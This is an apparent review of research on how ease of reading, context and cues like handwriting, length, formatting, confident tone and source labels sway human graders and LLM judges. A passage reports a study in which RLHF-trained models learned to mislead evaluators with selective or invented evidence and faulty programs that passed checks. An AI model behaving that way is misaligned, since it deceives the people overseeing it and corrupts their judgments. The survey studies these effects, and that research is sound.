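People may stop relying on ease when they can see an irrelevant reason for it, which psychologists call discounting. In a 1991 study by Schwarz and colleagues, the ease of recalling examples of assertive behaviour affected how assertive people thought they were, but not when they could attribute the feeling to something unrelated. Daniel Oppenheimer found in 2004 that people discount spontaneously when they judge how common things are, and that they sometimes overcorrect. A grader who notices that an answer has eight headings and little content might similarly mark it down for its formatting.

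Judges should find it easier to discount fluency in pairwise grading, because a difference in layout is more obvious when the two answers are side by side. Comparison might then weaken the effect of fluency on the grade, or even reverse it. This should apply more to headings and bold text than to subtler features such as smooth prose, which a judge may not recognise as a reason the answer is easy to read.

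General warnings don't seem to be enough to make people discount fluency. Ye and colleagues found that the truth effect was about the same whether or not experimenters warned people before the test that some statements might be false (0.38 with a warning and 0.37 without). The task people did when they first saw the statements mattered much more. The effect was 0.42 when they had done an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting each statement was, but only 0.10 when they had judged whether the statements were true. Graders evaluate answers from the start, so repetition may affect them less than it affects casual readers.

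### Ease relative to what people expect

In a 1998 experiment by Whittlesea and Williams, people read words and non-words aloud and said which ones they had seen earlier. Some of the non-words, such as "phrawg", looked strange but sounded like real words. People processed these more slowly than ordinary words, yet were more likely to mistake them for items they had seen earlier. The most likely reason is that "phrawg" was easier to say than its spelling suggested. This idea, called relative fluency, is that people respond to the difference between how easy something is to process and how easy the context led them to expect it to be.

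Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke applied the idea to judgments of truth in 2008. They showed people a series of statements printed at one level of contrast, then a statement at the same level or a different one. People rated a high-contrast statement as truer than a low-contrast one when the contrast had just changed. Contrast had no effect when it stayed the same.

In 2009, Dechêne, Stahl, Hansen and Wänke tested whether the effect of repetition also depends on context. Some people judged a mixed list of repeated and new statements, while others judged only repeated ones. Repetition made statements seem truer only in the mixed list. The same pattern appeared when people rated how much they liked things they had seen before. In a mixed list, repeated statements gain credibility and new ones seem to lose some. Relative fluency would also explain why the 2010 meta-analysis found a larger effect when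 it compared ratings of repeated statements with those of new ones than with earlier ratings of the same statements.

In *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts* (2015), Newman, Garry and colleagues paired claims with photos that gave no evidence about them. One claim was that macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches. Some people saw it with a photo of macadamia nuts, some with an unrelated photo of a trash can, and some with no photo. Related photos should make relevant thoughts come to mind more easily, and unrelated photos less easily.

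The table combines the results of seven of the paper's eight experiments, grouped by experimental design. It shows how much adding a photo to a claim changed people's readiness to answer "true", on a scale from signal detection theory. Positive numbers mean the photo made people more willing to believe the claim.

| What each person saw | Effect of related photos | Effect of unrelated photos |
|---|---|---|
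| Related photos, unrelated photos and no photos | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| One kind of photo, and no photos | 0.17 | −0.10 |
| Only one of the three conditions | −0.02 | −0.06 |

Related photos increased belief when the same person also saw claims without photos, but not when every claim had a photo. The last row comes from two experiments with 602 people in total. The 95% confidence interval for its related-photo effect runs from −0.11 to 0.07, so a lack of data alone is unlikely to explain why no effect appeared.

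Unrelated photos reduced belief only when people saw no related ones. Newman and colleagues suggest that people who saw both kinds looked for connections even where there were none. They also think related photos may give people false evidence for a claim as well as make it easier to process. One participant in a pilot study judged the claim about macadamia nuts true because the nuts in the photo looked a bit like peaches.

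Attention could also explain the difference between designs. When photos appear with only some items, the change may draw attention to them as something that might matter. When photos are always present, people may turn to other cues, such as how familiar a name is. Newman and colleagues could not rule this out. The practical prediction for grading is similar, because a judge who sees one formatted answer and one plain one will notice the formatting, whether or not it makes reading feel easier.

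The print-contrast evidence for relative fluency is now in doubt. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online studies based on the 2008 experiment. People read high-contrast statements faster, so the manipulation worked, but neither the contrast nor a sudden change in it affected how true the statements seemed. They combined their results with those of earlier studies and concluded that the effect of colour contrast on judged truth may be less robust than researchers had thought. The photo and repetition experiments are better evidence that context matters.

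### Effects without a contrast

If only relative fluency mattered, ease would have no effect on people who see only easy items or only hard ones. Forster, Gerger and Leder (2015), in *Everything's Relative?*, tested this with simple line drawings, some clear and some covered in visual noise. In one experiment, 64 people saw either only clear drawings or only noisy ones. In the other, 33 people saw both kinds. Participants in both experiments rated how easy each drawing was to perceive and how much they liked it. The table gives mean ratings out of 7, averaged over the four display times.

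| Rating | Noisy drawings | Clear drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Ease, when each person saw one kind | 5.3 | 6.2 |
| Ease, when each person saw both | 5.2 | 6.7 |
| Liking, when each person saw one kind | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Liking, when each person saw both | 3.2 | 4.3 |

People who saw only clear drawings could still tell that they were easy to perceive. But people liked clear drawings more only when they saw both clear and noisy ones. This suggests that a feeling of ease can arise without contrast, and that contrast changes how much people use it. An experiment that Hansen and Wänke published in 2008 suggests the same thing. Earlier tasks led people to expect something easy or hard, and then they thought of either two or eight arguments about voting over the internet. The ease of finding arguments affected their attitudes only when it was unexpected, although they reported the same ease whether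 or not they expected it.

Forster and colleagues also argue that their results count against discounting. The difference in clarity was most obvious to people who saw both kinds of drawing, so they had the best chance to correct for it, yet clarity affected liking only in that group.

Contrast between levels of ease seems to matter less for memory. Lanska, Olds and Westerman (2014) found that ease affected people's judgments of whether they had seen a word before about as much when each person experienced only one level of ease as when each experienced both. Ye and colleagues found that repetition had an effect of 0.38 on judged truth when the same people judged both repeated and new statements, and 0.17 when separate groups judged them. That difference was not statistically significant. The second figure rests on only five results, and its confidence interval, from −0.28 to 0.61, is compatible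 with no effect and with one larger than the usual truth effect.

Ease can therefore affect some judgments without a contrast between easy and hard items. For judgments of truth and liking, most direct tests show that this contrast strengthens the effect, but far fewer studies have given easy and hard items to separate groups than to the same group.

### Where the two theories disagree

Evaluability implies that comparing two answers gives more weight to qualities that are hard to judge alone, such as completeness, while relative fluency implies that it gives more weight to ease of reading, because the difference in ease becomes noticeable. Applying relative fluency to pairwise grading is an extrapolation, since most of these experiments showed people one item after another. A person who scores a series of answers therefore already experiences contrasts in ease, so pairwise grading may increase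 the influence of ease less for that person than for an LLM judge.

Both theories could be right at once, in which case the result depends on how much each weight changes. A simple model can illustrate this. Suppose a judge gives each answer a score of

score = e × quality + b × cue

where e is how much the judge responds to quality and b is how much the judge responds to the cue, here an easy-to-read layout. Answer A has a quality of 8 and a cue value of 2, while answer B has a quality of 6 and a cue value of 6. A is the better answer and B is the more polished one. All of these numbers are invented for illustration.

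| Situation | e | b | Score of A | Score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate evaluation | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.6 | B |
| Joint evaluation, quality easier to judge | 1 | 0.3 | 8.6 | 7.8 | A |
| Joint evaluation, quality easier to judge and cue amplified | 1 | 0.9 | 9.8 | 11.4 | B |

The second row shows evaluability acting alone, and the third adds relative fluency. Whether A wins depends on the ratio of b to e. B leads by 4 on the cue, which is worth 4 × b/e points of quality to the judge. This is 4 points in separate evaluation, 1.2 in the second row and 3.6 in the third. A leads by 2 points in actual quality, so A wins only in the second row.

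In the third row, comparison slightly reduces the cue's value relative to quality, from 4 points to 3.6, even though B's lead in the final score grows from 0.6 to 1.6. If the judge chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, B's chance of winning rises from 65% to 83%. The judge has become more sensitive to both features, so it chooses the worse answer more consistently. Repeated judgments would agree more often but be less accurate.

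### Why more flips need not mean more bias

When two answers are equally good, quality cancels out of the model, and the difference between their scores depends only on b. An experiment with such pairs can detect relative fluency but not the benefit that evaluability predicts, because there is no better answer for the judge to find.

When two answers are equally good, a forced choice is also extremely sensitive to the cue. Suppose both answers have a quality of 7, their cue values are again 2 and 6, e is 1 and b is only 0.01. The scores are 7.02 and 7.06. A judge who has to give whole-number scores awards 7 to both, so the cue appears to have no effect, but one who has to choose the higher-scoring answer picks B every time.

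Now suppose that both answers start with a cue value of 2, so their scores are identical and the judge chooses at random. Raising B's cue value to 6 reverses the choice in about 50% of pairs (the flip rate) but changes none of the rounded scores. The judge gives the cue the same tiny weight in both formats, too small for B's lead on the cue to make up for a quality gap of even a tenth of a point.

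Random variation in the judge's choices changes this result. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of 0.04 gives B only a 51% chance of winning. A nearly deterministic judge, such as a language model set to give its most probable response, could therefore have a much higher flip rate than an inconsistent person who gives the cue the same weight.

Rounding doesn't always hide the cue's effect. If an answer's score is just below a rounding boundary, an extra 0.04 can raise the rounded score by a whole point. With scores spread evenly, this would happen to about 4% of answers, so the effect would show up in the average over many answers even though most individual scores stayed the same.

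A fair comparison between formats therefore needs more than flip rates on equally good answers. Allowing ties would help if judges use them. A better test would include pairs in which the plainer answer is better by a known amount, to measure how large its advantage must be before the judge chooses it. This would express the cue's effect in points of quality, which researchers can compare between formats.

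### What each theory predicts

The table compares what should happen to each weight when a judge moves from separate to joint evaluation. "Absolute fluency" is the idea that ease has the same effect whatever the context. The cue is again an easy-to-read layout.

| Theory | Weight of quality | Weight of the cue | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluability | Rises if quality is hard to judge alone | Little change | A good rubric or reference answer improves separate grading in a similar way |
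| Relative fluency | No change | Rises if the answers differ in ease | The cue matters more in a mixed series of answers than in a uniform one |
| Absolute fluency | No change | No change | The cue matters equally in mixed and uniform series |
| Discounting | No change | Falls, perhaps below zero | Obvious cues lose more influence than subtle ones |

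## Experiments on people grading student work and AI answers

A neat essay may get a better grade because it is easier to read. A simpler explanation is that neat essays may be better on average, just as people who sound sure may usually be right. A grader who has noticed this could infer quality from neatness or a confident tone, even if neat essays didn't feel any easier to read.

The inference and fluency explanations are hard to tell apart when a cue makes a text easier to read. They make different predictions about long explanations and technical vocabulary, which take more effort to read but may suggest knowledge. Evaluability is compatible with both. It explains why a cue matters more when quality is hard to judge, but not why graders think well of the cue.

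### Handwriting

Handwriting is an easy cue to test because researchers can show graders the same essay in a neat copy and an untidy one. In a 1927 study by James, teachers scored four average compositions by high school seniors, two in good handwriting and two in poor. Two months later, James switched the handwriting of two papers and the teachers scored them again. Neat papers scored 9 points higher than untidy ones of similar quality.

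*It Is More Than Just the Message* (Graham, Harris and Hebert, 2011) describes this study and combines the results of 17 later papers on presentation. In most of the experiments, researchers made two versions of the same text, and teachers, trainee teachers or university staff scored each version separately (pointwise grading).

| Change to the essay | Number of results | Average change in score, in standard deviations |
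|---|---|---|
| Poor but readable handwriting instead of good | 9 | −0.76 |
| Grammar errors | 5 | −0.56 |
| Typed instead of handwritten | 7 | −0.48 |
| Spelling errors | 5 | −0.38 |

A drop of 0.76 standard deviations would move an average essay from the 50th percentile to about the 22nd. In most of the handwriting experiments, the graders were supposed to score the content.

*On Writing Legibly* (2010), by the psychologist Rainer Greifeneder and colleagues, reported three experiments in which people rated essays more highly when the handwriting was legible, and linked this to ease of reading. *Towards a better understanding of the legibility bias in performance assessments* (2012), by Greifeneder, Zelt and colleagues, added a pre-test and two more experiments, with 132 students in total. Participants evaluated several essays of varying quality, and neat copies were rated higher than untidy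 ones in both experiments. For each essay, one group saw the neat copy and another the untidy one, and the groups swapped roles from essay to essay, so a group of unusually generous graders could not have produced the effect.

The 2012 experiments also tested whether the bias arose because graders guessed from neat handwriting that a woman wrote the essay and marked it accordingly, but the results did not support this. Reber and Greifeneder (2017), in *Processing Fluency in Education*, think the main cause is fluency. The ease of reading neat handwriting feels mildly pleasant, and graders mistake that feeling for a reaction to the essay or its author.

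Even with gender ruled out, graders may infer other things from handwriting. They may assume that a student who writes neatly has also taken care over the content. They may also read less of an untidy essay. In 1929, Sheppard described scorers who might give up partway through, or skip the text and award the grade they thought the student deserved. The essay would then lose marks because the grader missed some of its content, regardless of how hard it felt to read.

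According to Reber and Greifeneder, graders in the 2010 experiments corrected for the bias after a warning about the undue influence of legibility. Discounting predicts this, but graders who had deliberately used neatness as evidence could respond the same way. The warning was also more specific than the general ones that made little difference to the truth effect.

If graders respond to relative fluency, untidy handwriting should lower scores more when the same person grades both neat and untidy work. The results that Graham and colleagues collected fit this prediction. The average effect was −1.17 in the three experiments that compared scores from the same teachers (−1.10, −1.10 and −1.30), and −0.49 in the six that compared separate groups of graders. But the first three used writing by pupils in grades 6 and 8, while the others used work by older students. Handwriting generally mattered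 more for school work (−1.03) than for university work (−0.39), so the writers' age could explain the difference instead.

Teachers may also let only some features of presentation affect their grades. Klein and Taub (2005), in *The effect of variations in handwriting and print on evaluation*, gave 53 teachers compositions that impartial experts had graded at 80%. They varied the legibility, the writing tool and decorative touches such as colour and underlining. The teachers' grades reflected only the features they considered fair and relevant. This suggests that the teachers judged what each feature meant, and is hard to explain as an automatic response to ease of reading.

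Handwriting may be a valid cue in ordinary exams, because neat handwriting goes with better content, as Xu and Gong (2017) note in *Statistical discrimination, Halo Effect, Cognitive Fluency and Measurement Error*. To break this link, they created several handwritten versions of each of 800 essays from a ninth-grade exam in China. One extra point for handwriting, on a scale from 0 to 5, raised the content score by 2.2 to 2.7 points out of 60. If the effect is linear, the gap between the worst and best handwriting is worth 11 to 13.5 points. Xu and Gong also designed experiments to separate the effects of inference, fluency and general impressions of the student, which most handwriting studies cannot do. But their published summary gives only the total bias, so it does not show which explanation is right.

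### Typed essays and spelling errors

Essays that are easier to read don't always get higher marks. Graham and colleagues found that typed copies of handwritten essays scored 0.48 standard deviations lower than the originals, even though the wording and errors were the same. In a 1990 study by Arnold and colleagues, scorers preferred handwritten essays despite finding them harder to read. They seemed to sympathise more with the writers and gave them the benefit of the doubt, while they expected typed work to be polished.

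The best explanation is probably that graders held typed essays to a higher standard. This resembles the scarf and coat experiment, in which people compared each present with others of its kind. Typing may also make errors easier to spot. The experiments can't separate these two causes because they did not vary what graders expected. They show, however, that another factor can outweigh ease of reading.

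Fluency and inference both predict lower marks for misspelled essays, because spelling errors slow the reader down and suggest carelessness. Fluency also seems to predict a larger penalty for more errors, but the penalty did not grow with the error rate. An essay with 3% of its words misspelled lost 0.59 standard deviations, and essays with 5% misspelled lost 0.50 and 0.32. In the experiment with the highest error rate, 13%, there was no penalty. The experiments used different essays and graders, so this comparison is weak evidence against fluency.

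### What graders know about the student

Information about a student can change the grade given to the same essay. In an experiment that John Malouff and colleagues published in 2013, university teachers and teaching assistants graded a student's written work after grading either a good or a poor talk by the same student. Those who had seen the good talk gave the written work higher marks, although the two pieces of work were unrelated. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which an impression of one quality affects judgments of another.

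Malouff and Einar Thorsteinsson later combined 20 experiments in which graders received irrelevant information about students, such as their ethnic background, attractiveness or earlier results. The average effect was 0.36 standard deviations. In an interview with Rebecca Vukovic for *The Research Files Episode 23*, Malouff said this was equivalent to about four or five points out of 100.

Fluency is unlikely to cause the halo effect here, because hearing a good talk doesn't make the speaker's essay easier to read. Malouff attributes the effect to expectations, which makes it a form of inference. Students who do well at one task often do well at another, so using one performance to judge another may be valid on average but unfair to an individual student. The experiments do not test evaluability, because graders scored the work separately and the experiments did not vary how hard its quality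 was to judge.

Expectations may also affect which errors a grader notices. Malouff told Vukovic that he once gave a high mark to a thesis by a student who had done well in his course, then learned from a second marker that it contained many errors he had missed.

### Essay length

The effect of length is harder to isolate than that of handwriting. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) analysed a large set of essays scored by highly trained raters. Longer essays got higher scores, even after the analysis accounted for the writers' language proficiency. In a separate experiment, trainee teachers gave less credit for length than professional raters did.

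The professionals might have been biased, or they might have learned that good essays need room to develop an argument. Neither part of the research tested the effect of adding empty padding to an otherwise identical essay, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations. Inference explains a preference for length better than fluency does. The raters scored essays individually, so it's also unclear whether length would matter more if they compared essays directly.

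In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers often preferred the weaker of two documents when it was longer. This is a closer test of length in pairwise grading, though it does not fully isolate the effect of length.

### Confident and complex AI answers

Graders of AI answers face a similar problem, since a chatbot can sound knowledgeable even when it is wrong. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied how this affects paid annotators. The annotators saw two answers together but rated each separately from 1 to 5, a format between pointwise and pairwise grading.

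In the first experiment, one group of annotators rated the overall quality of 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers. Another group checked the same texts for ten types of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the material in the prompt lowered it much less.

Evaluability could explain this. Anyone can see that an answer is a refusal, while finding a factual error takes knowledge or research. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement between annotators was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors. Seeing a second answer apparently did not make facts easy to judge, though there was no single-answer condition to compare with. Another possible explanation is that users find refusals more annoying. Unreliable fact-checking would also make the link between factual errors and ratings look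 weaker than it is.

The experiment also produced something like a halo effect. Some pairs included an answer to a different prompt. Annotators correctly marked this answer as irrelevant, but they were also more likely to say that it contained factual errors and contradicted itself. They had been instructed to judge factual accuracy regardless of the prompt.

Hosking and colleagues then varied style by giving five models hidden instructions. Some instructions asked for cautious, uncertain answers, some for authoritative, persuasive ones, some for short words and simple language, and some for long words and technical terms. Separate groups of annotators rated quality, checked for errors, and judged how assertive and complex the answers were.

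Changing a model's tone can also change how many mistakes it makes, so the researchers themselves checked a sample of 300 answers for each type of error to estimate the true rates. The table leaves out refusals.

| Style requested | Factual errors found by annotators | Factual errors found by researchers | Misrepresentations found by annotators | Misrepresentations found by researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
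| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

The researchers found factual errors about twice as often in authoritative answers as in cautious ones, but the annotators reported them less than a third as often in authoritative answers as in cautious ones. In cautious answers, the annotators reported factual errors about 57% as often as the researchers did, compared with only 9% as often in authoritative answers. The cautious answers may have had fewer errors because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims.

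The researchers' figures are uncertain because they cover only 300 answers, about 60 for each of the five styles, and the researchers knew what they were testing. Still, the error rates found by the annotators and the researchers moved in opposite directions, so a real difference in accuracy cannot explain why the annotators trusted authoritative answers more.

Authoritative and complex answers also received slightly higher overall ratings than answers with no style instruction, while cautious answers received the lowest. Part of the penalty for caution came from refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24%. Across all answers, overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with perceived assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. These correlations don't establish a cause, since good answers may also seem more assertive.

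The preference for complex answers is hard to explain by fluency, which predicts that simple language should do better. Reber and Greifeneder cite a 2006 study by Daniel Oppenheimer in which people judged the writers of more complex essays to be less intelligent. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, annotators may have taken technical language as a sign of expertise. This cue was somewhat valid, because the researchers found fewer factual errors in complex answers than in simple ones. But perceived complexity and assertiveness tended to go together, so some of the preference for complexity may have been a preference for confidence.

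Plain inference also best explains the effect of tone, and evaluability explains why annotators needed a shortcut. Annotators had instructions to check facts using Google or Wikipedia, but they may have seen less need to do so when an answer sounded authoritative than when it sounded hesitant. To test this, an experimenter could record how often annotators search, or give some of them a list of the correct facts. If evaluability matters, tone should have less influence on those with the list.

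Attention also affects ratings. Overall ratings correlated more strongly with almost all of the specific errors when annotators had looked for those errors first. People may therefore still care about factual accuracy even if it has little weight in their ordinary ratings.

Elangovan and colleagues recommend breaking an answer into individual facts and checking each one, so that smooth writing influences graders less. They sampled 19 papers from leading medical journals and found that nine relied on rating scales to assess whether AI answers were factually correct and complete. If confident language affects medical graders as it affected these annotators, such ratings could make a model look more accurate than it is.

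### Persuasive wrong answers

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) created deliberately flawed answers and asked crowdworkers, experts and language models to compare them in pairs. Answers with factual errors did better than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors, which are more visible flaws.

Fluency could explain the penalty for bad grammar, but not the one for short answers, which are quick to read. Evaluability explains both, since anyone can spot clumsy grammar or a missing paragraph, particularly with another answer alongside. Inference is another possible explanation, because poor English and brief answers may suggest a lack of knowledge. The design cannot distinguish between these three explanations. The ranking of flaws also depends partly on how severe the researchers made each one, since it is hard to say how many grammatical errors should count as much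 as one false statement.

Wu and Aji also asked crowdworkers to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, but this did not significantly improve the evaluations. A separate question about accuracy should have helped if the crowdworkers had noticed the factual errors but given them too little weight. They may instead have missed the errors altogether, in which case comparing two answers would not have helped either.

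Longer explanations can also make people more confident in an answer, even when the extra length does not make the answer more accurate. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, where people read a model's answers with explanations and judged how likely each answer was to be correct, which is pointwise grading of accuracy.

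This result counts against fluency as the main cause, because longer explanations normally take more effort to read. People probably assume that someone who can explain an answer at length is more likely to know it. Hosking and colleagues similarly found that overall ratings rose with length until answers became repetitive. This is only a correlation, and the longer answers may have been more useful. Steyvers and colleagues' evidence is stronger because they asked about correctness, which extra detail does not improve.

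Training on human judgments may teach models to exploit these weaknesses. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers people approve of. Participants had a few minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. One task involved questions about long passages, and the other involved computer programs.

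After training, the models were better at convincing participants but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that participants accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. The models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the tests participants tried.

The trained models' programs were also less readable, which is the opposite of what fluency would predict. Ordinary inference fits the result better, since passing a few tests is usually a good sign that a program works. Evaluability matters too, because participants had little time and no answer key. But the experiment compared whole models instead of varying one cue at a time, so it can't isolate why people became easier to fool.

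The evidence for a similar effect on tone is weaker. Hosking and colleagues found that, at the same rated quality, Llama 2, which was trained with this method, sounded more assertive than a model from Cohere that was trained on human ratings in a different way. They call the evidence preliminary because the two models also differed in other respects.

### What users expect of a model

Users may form an opinion of a model before they see any of its answers. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models. An introductory page either described the model accurately or presented it as a better or worse one. Someone using GPT-3.5, for example, might read that it was GPT-5. The page also showed scores for reasoning, speed and creativity, and compared the model with others in its family.

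Participants then used the model to recreate a picture, write a job application message and invent funny phrases from sets of letters. Each person rated only one model (separate evaluation), before and after the session, and rated it as a whole rather than grading individual answers.

Before using the model, people who had read an inflated description of it rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had read an understated one. After the session, those who had read the inflated description lowered their ratings and the others raised theirs. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people had actually used, and the description had no significant effect.

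Morabito and colleagues then looked at what predicted the change in each person's ratings. They measured usefulness and ease of use on one scale and intelligence on another. The table shows how far the ratings moved, in standard deviations, for a one-standard-deviation increase in each predictor.

| Predictor | Change in rated usefulness and ease of use | Change in rated intelligence |
|---|---|---|
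| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| How well the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Gain in confidence about doing the tasks with the model | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Neither figure for quality was statistically significant. Morabito and colleagues conclude that users' ratings reflect expectations more than performance, and that the description still influenced people after they had used the model.

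The second conclusion is less secure than the first ratings suggest. The paper reports that the gap between the groups narrowed but did not close, and it gives no averages or significance test for the remaining gap. The figures in the table also describe changes in ratings, not final ratings. Someone who expected an excellent model and got one would have no reason to change their rating, so performance could strongly affect final ratings without predicting the change.

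Noise in the quality scores could also have hidden a relationship. GPT-5 assigned the scores, which correlated with the average human rating at only 0.30, about the same as the correlation between individual human raters. The link with met expectations is partly unsurprising, since people who say a model exceeded their expectations are likely to raise their opinion of it.

Fluency cannot easily explain the effect of the description, because the description didn't make the model's answers easier to read. Inference best explains the first ratings, since a newer model with higher scores usually is better. Evaluability comes closer to explaining what happened next. The description gave people a standard for judging the model, much as typing seems to have raised the standard for student essays, and a model could disappoint them by falling short of it.

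If people treat a flattering description as evidence, they should give the same model a higher final rating, but if they treat it as a standard, they should give it a lower one. A full set of final ratings, with a test of the difference between groups, would show which influence was stronger. Participants still would not have judged identical answers, though, because the description affected how they used the model. In the phrase-writing task, those with inflated expectations sent more and shorter messages, and their final phrases were about twice as close to the model's own wording.

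Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding a model's identity from raters, or measuring the raters' expectations and adjusting for them. Chatbot Arena already hides model names until people have voted, which removes this cue unless voters recognise a model from its writing.

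## Experiments on model judges, with people as the comparison

Model judges are easier to experiment on than people. A researcher can give a model the same answer with and without a misleading cue, and if each prompt is fresh, the first verdict can't affect the second. Most experiments on LLM judges work this way. Only a few also have people grade the same answers, so for many cues it is unclear whether people would make the same mistake.

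### Planting a cue

Researchers add some cues to the answer itself, such as padding, headings, a citation or a confident tone. They put others in a note beside it, for example that an expert wrote the answer or that most people prefer it. A note leaves the answer's wording unchanged, so the answer's quality stays the same. Padding an answer usually requires a language model to rewrite it, which may also correct an error or lose a fact.

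Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, reduced this problem by rewriting every answer twice. To study length, they had GPT-4o lengthen an answer and then shorten the result. They compared the long version with the shortened one and discarded the original, so any side effects of rewriting should appear in both.

Koo and colleagues published CoBBLEr, an early set of such tests, in 2023. Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, ran CoBBLEr on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. To test the influence of majority opinion, they had the model compare two answers twice, first with a note that 80% of people preferred one answer, then with the same note about the other. GPT-3.5 chose the answer described as popular both times in 52% of pairs, compared with 25% for a judge choosing at random. GPT-3.5's rate fell to 37% when it had to give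 a reason, and rose to 96% when the prompt told it to answer as most people would. In 2024, Jiayi Ye and colleagues extended the approach to twelve biases in a framework called CALM. The models in these early tests are now several generations old.

### Length and formatting in five judges

Soumik tested five later judges on 50 padded answers and on 50 answers written in both plain prose and markdown, a simple markup for headings, bullet points and bold text. The first two columns of numbers give signed scores, where a positive score means the judge favoured the cue and 0 means it had no preference. The last column covers the 30 markdown pairs that two people also judged.

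| Judge | Padding | Markdown | Chose markdown in 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | +0.44 | +0.40 | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 90% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 83% |
| Two people | not tested | not tested | 57% |

The five judges differed in how they responded to padding, but all of them usually chose the longer answer when it was more complete. Markdown had a larger effect than padding on every judge except Llama. Position had little effect, since no judge preferred one slot by more than 0.04 when the two answers were identical.

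The human figure is uncertain, partly because Soumik was one of the two annotators. The two annotators chose markdown in 63% and 50% of pairs, and agreed in only 53%. The 95% confidence interval for their average runs from about 44% to 70%, so people may have a modest preference for markdown or none. The four judges with strong preferences all scored above that range. The models could also declare a tie, which neither annotator did. Excluding ties, GPT-4o chose markdown 57% of the time, the same as the annotators' average, and Llama chose it 96% of the time.

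The models' preference for markdown may be partly reasonable. Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown every time for mathematics, where a step-by-step layout can help the reader. For creative writing, Claude had no preference and Gemini 2.5 Pro only a weak one (+0.25). Thirty pairs are too few to show whether people make the same distinction.

### Remedies that raise agreement but not fairness

Soumik also tested whether better prompts would reduce these preferences. One prompt included an instruction to reason step by step before giving a verdict. A combined remedy added scores on five criteria and ran each comparison in both orders, recording a tie if the two verdicts differed. The table shows how often each judge agreed with human labels on 400 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers, and how strongly it preferred padding.

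| Judge | Agreement, plain prompt | Agreement, combined remedy | Padding, plain prompt | Padding, step-by-step reasoning | Padding, combined remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 | 65.0% | 69.5% | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
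| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |

The combined remedy made Claude, Gemini Flash and Llama agree more with people's verdicts, but it also shifted their preferences towards padded answers. This may be because the people who labelled MT-Bench also favoured long answers, so a judge could agree with them more by becoming more biased. Soumik did not test this explanation. Whatever the cause, greater agreement with people is poor evidence that a remedy has removed a bias.

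Step-by-step reasoning weakened the preference for markdown, from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude. No remedy reliably reduced the preference for padding. In LLMBar, a test of model judges, one answer in each pair is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. Having GPT-4o judge each pair in both orders lowered its accuracy on this test from 73% to 62%, because correct verdicts became ties.

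### Labels that judges do not mention

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) changed only the labels beside the answers. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. The labels gave each text a date (1950 or 2025) or a source, such as a human expert, a language model or an unknown source. The researchers then swapped the labels and repeated the comparisons.

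On the questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72% of pairs when it had the newer date and in 42% when it had the older one. It chose the first answer in 62% of pairs when the labels credited it to an expert and the other to an unknown source, and in 44% with the labels swapped. Gemini responded less to dates, but authorship labels had a large effect on its verdicts about stories. It chose the first story in 83% of pairs when the labels credited it to a human and the other to a language model, and in 61% with the labels swapped.

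Some of the smaller effects could be due to chance. Texts credited to a language model did better than texts from an unknown source by only four or five verdicts in 100. A gap of that size would not be statistically significant even if every changed verdict went in the same direction.

The labels never appeared in either model's explanations, which referred to qualities such as clarity and completeness. The models had to give their choice before their reason, so the explanation probably came too late to affect the choice. Asking for reasons first might work better, but an explanation given afterwards doesn't reliably show which cues a judge used.

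Fluency cannot explain these effects, because a label doesn't make an answer easier to read. A better explanation is that judges infer quality from the label, since experts usually know more and an answer from 1950 may be out of date. That reasoning is weaker for stories, yet swapping their dates still changed GPT-4o's selection rate by 16 percentage points.

### Plausible explanations for wrong answers

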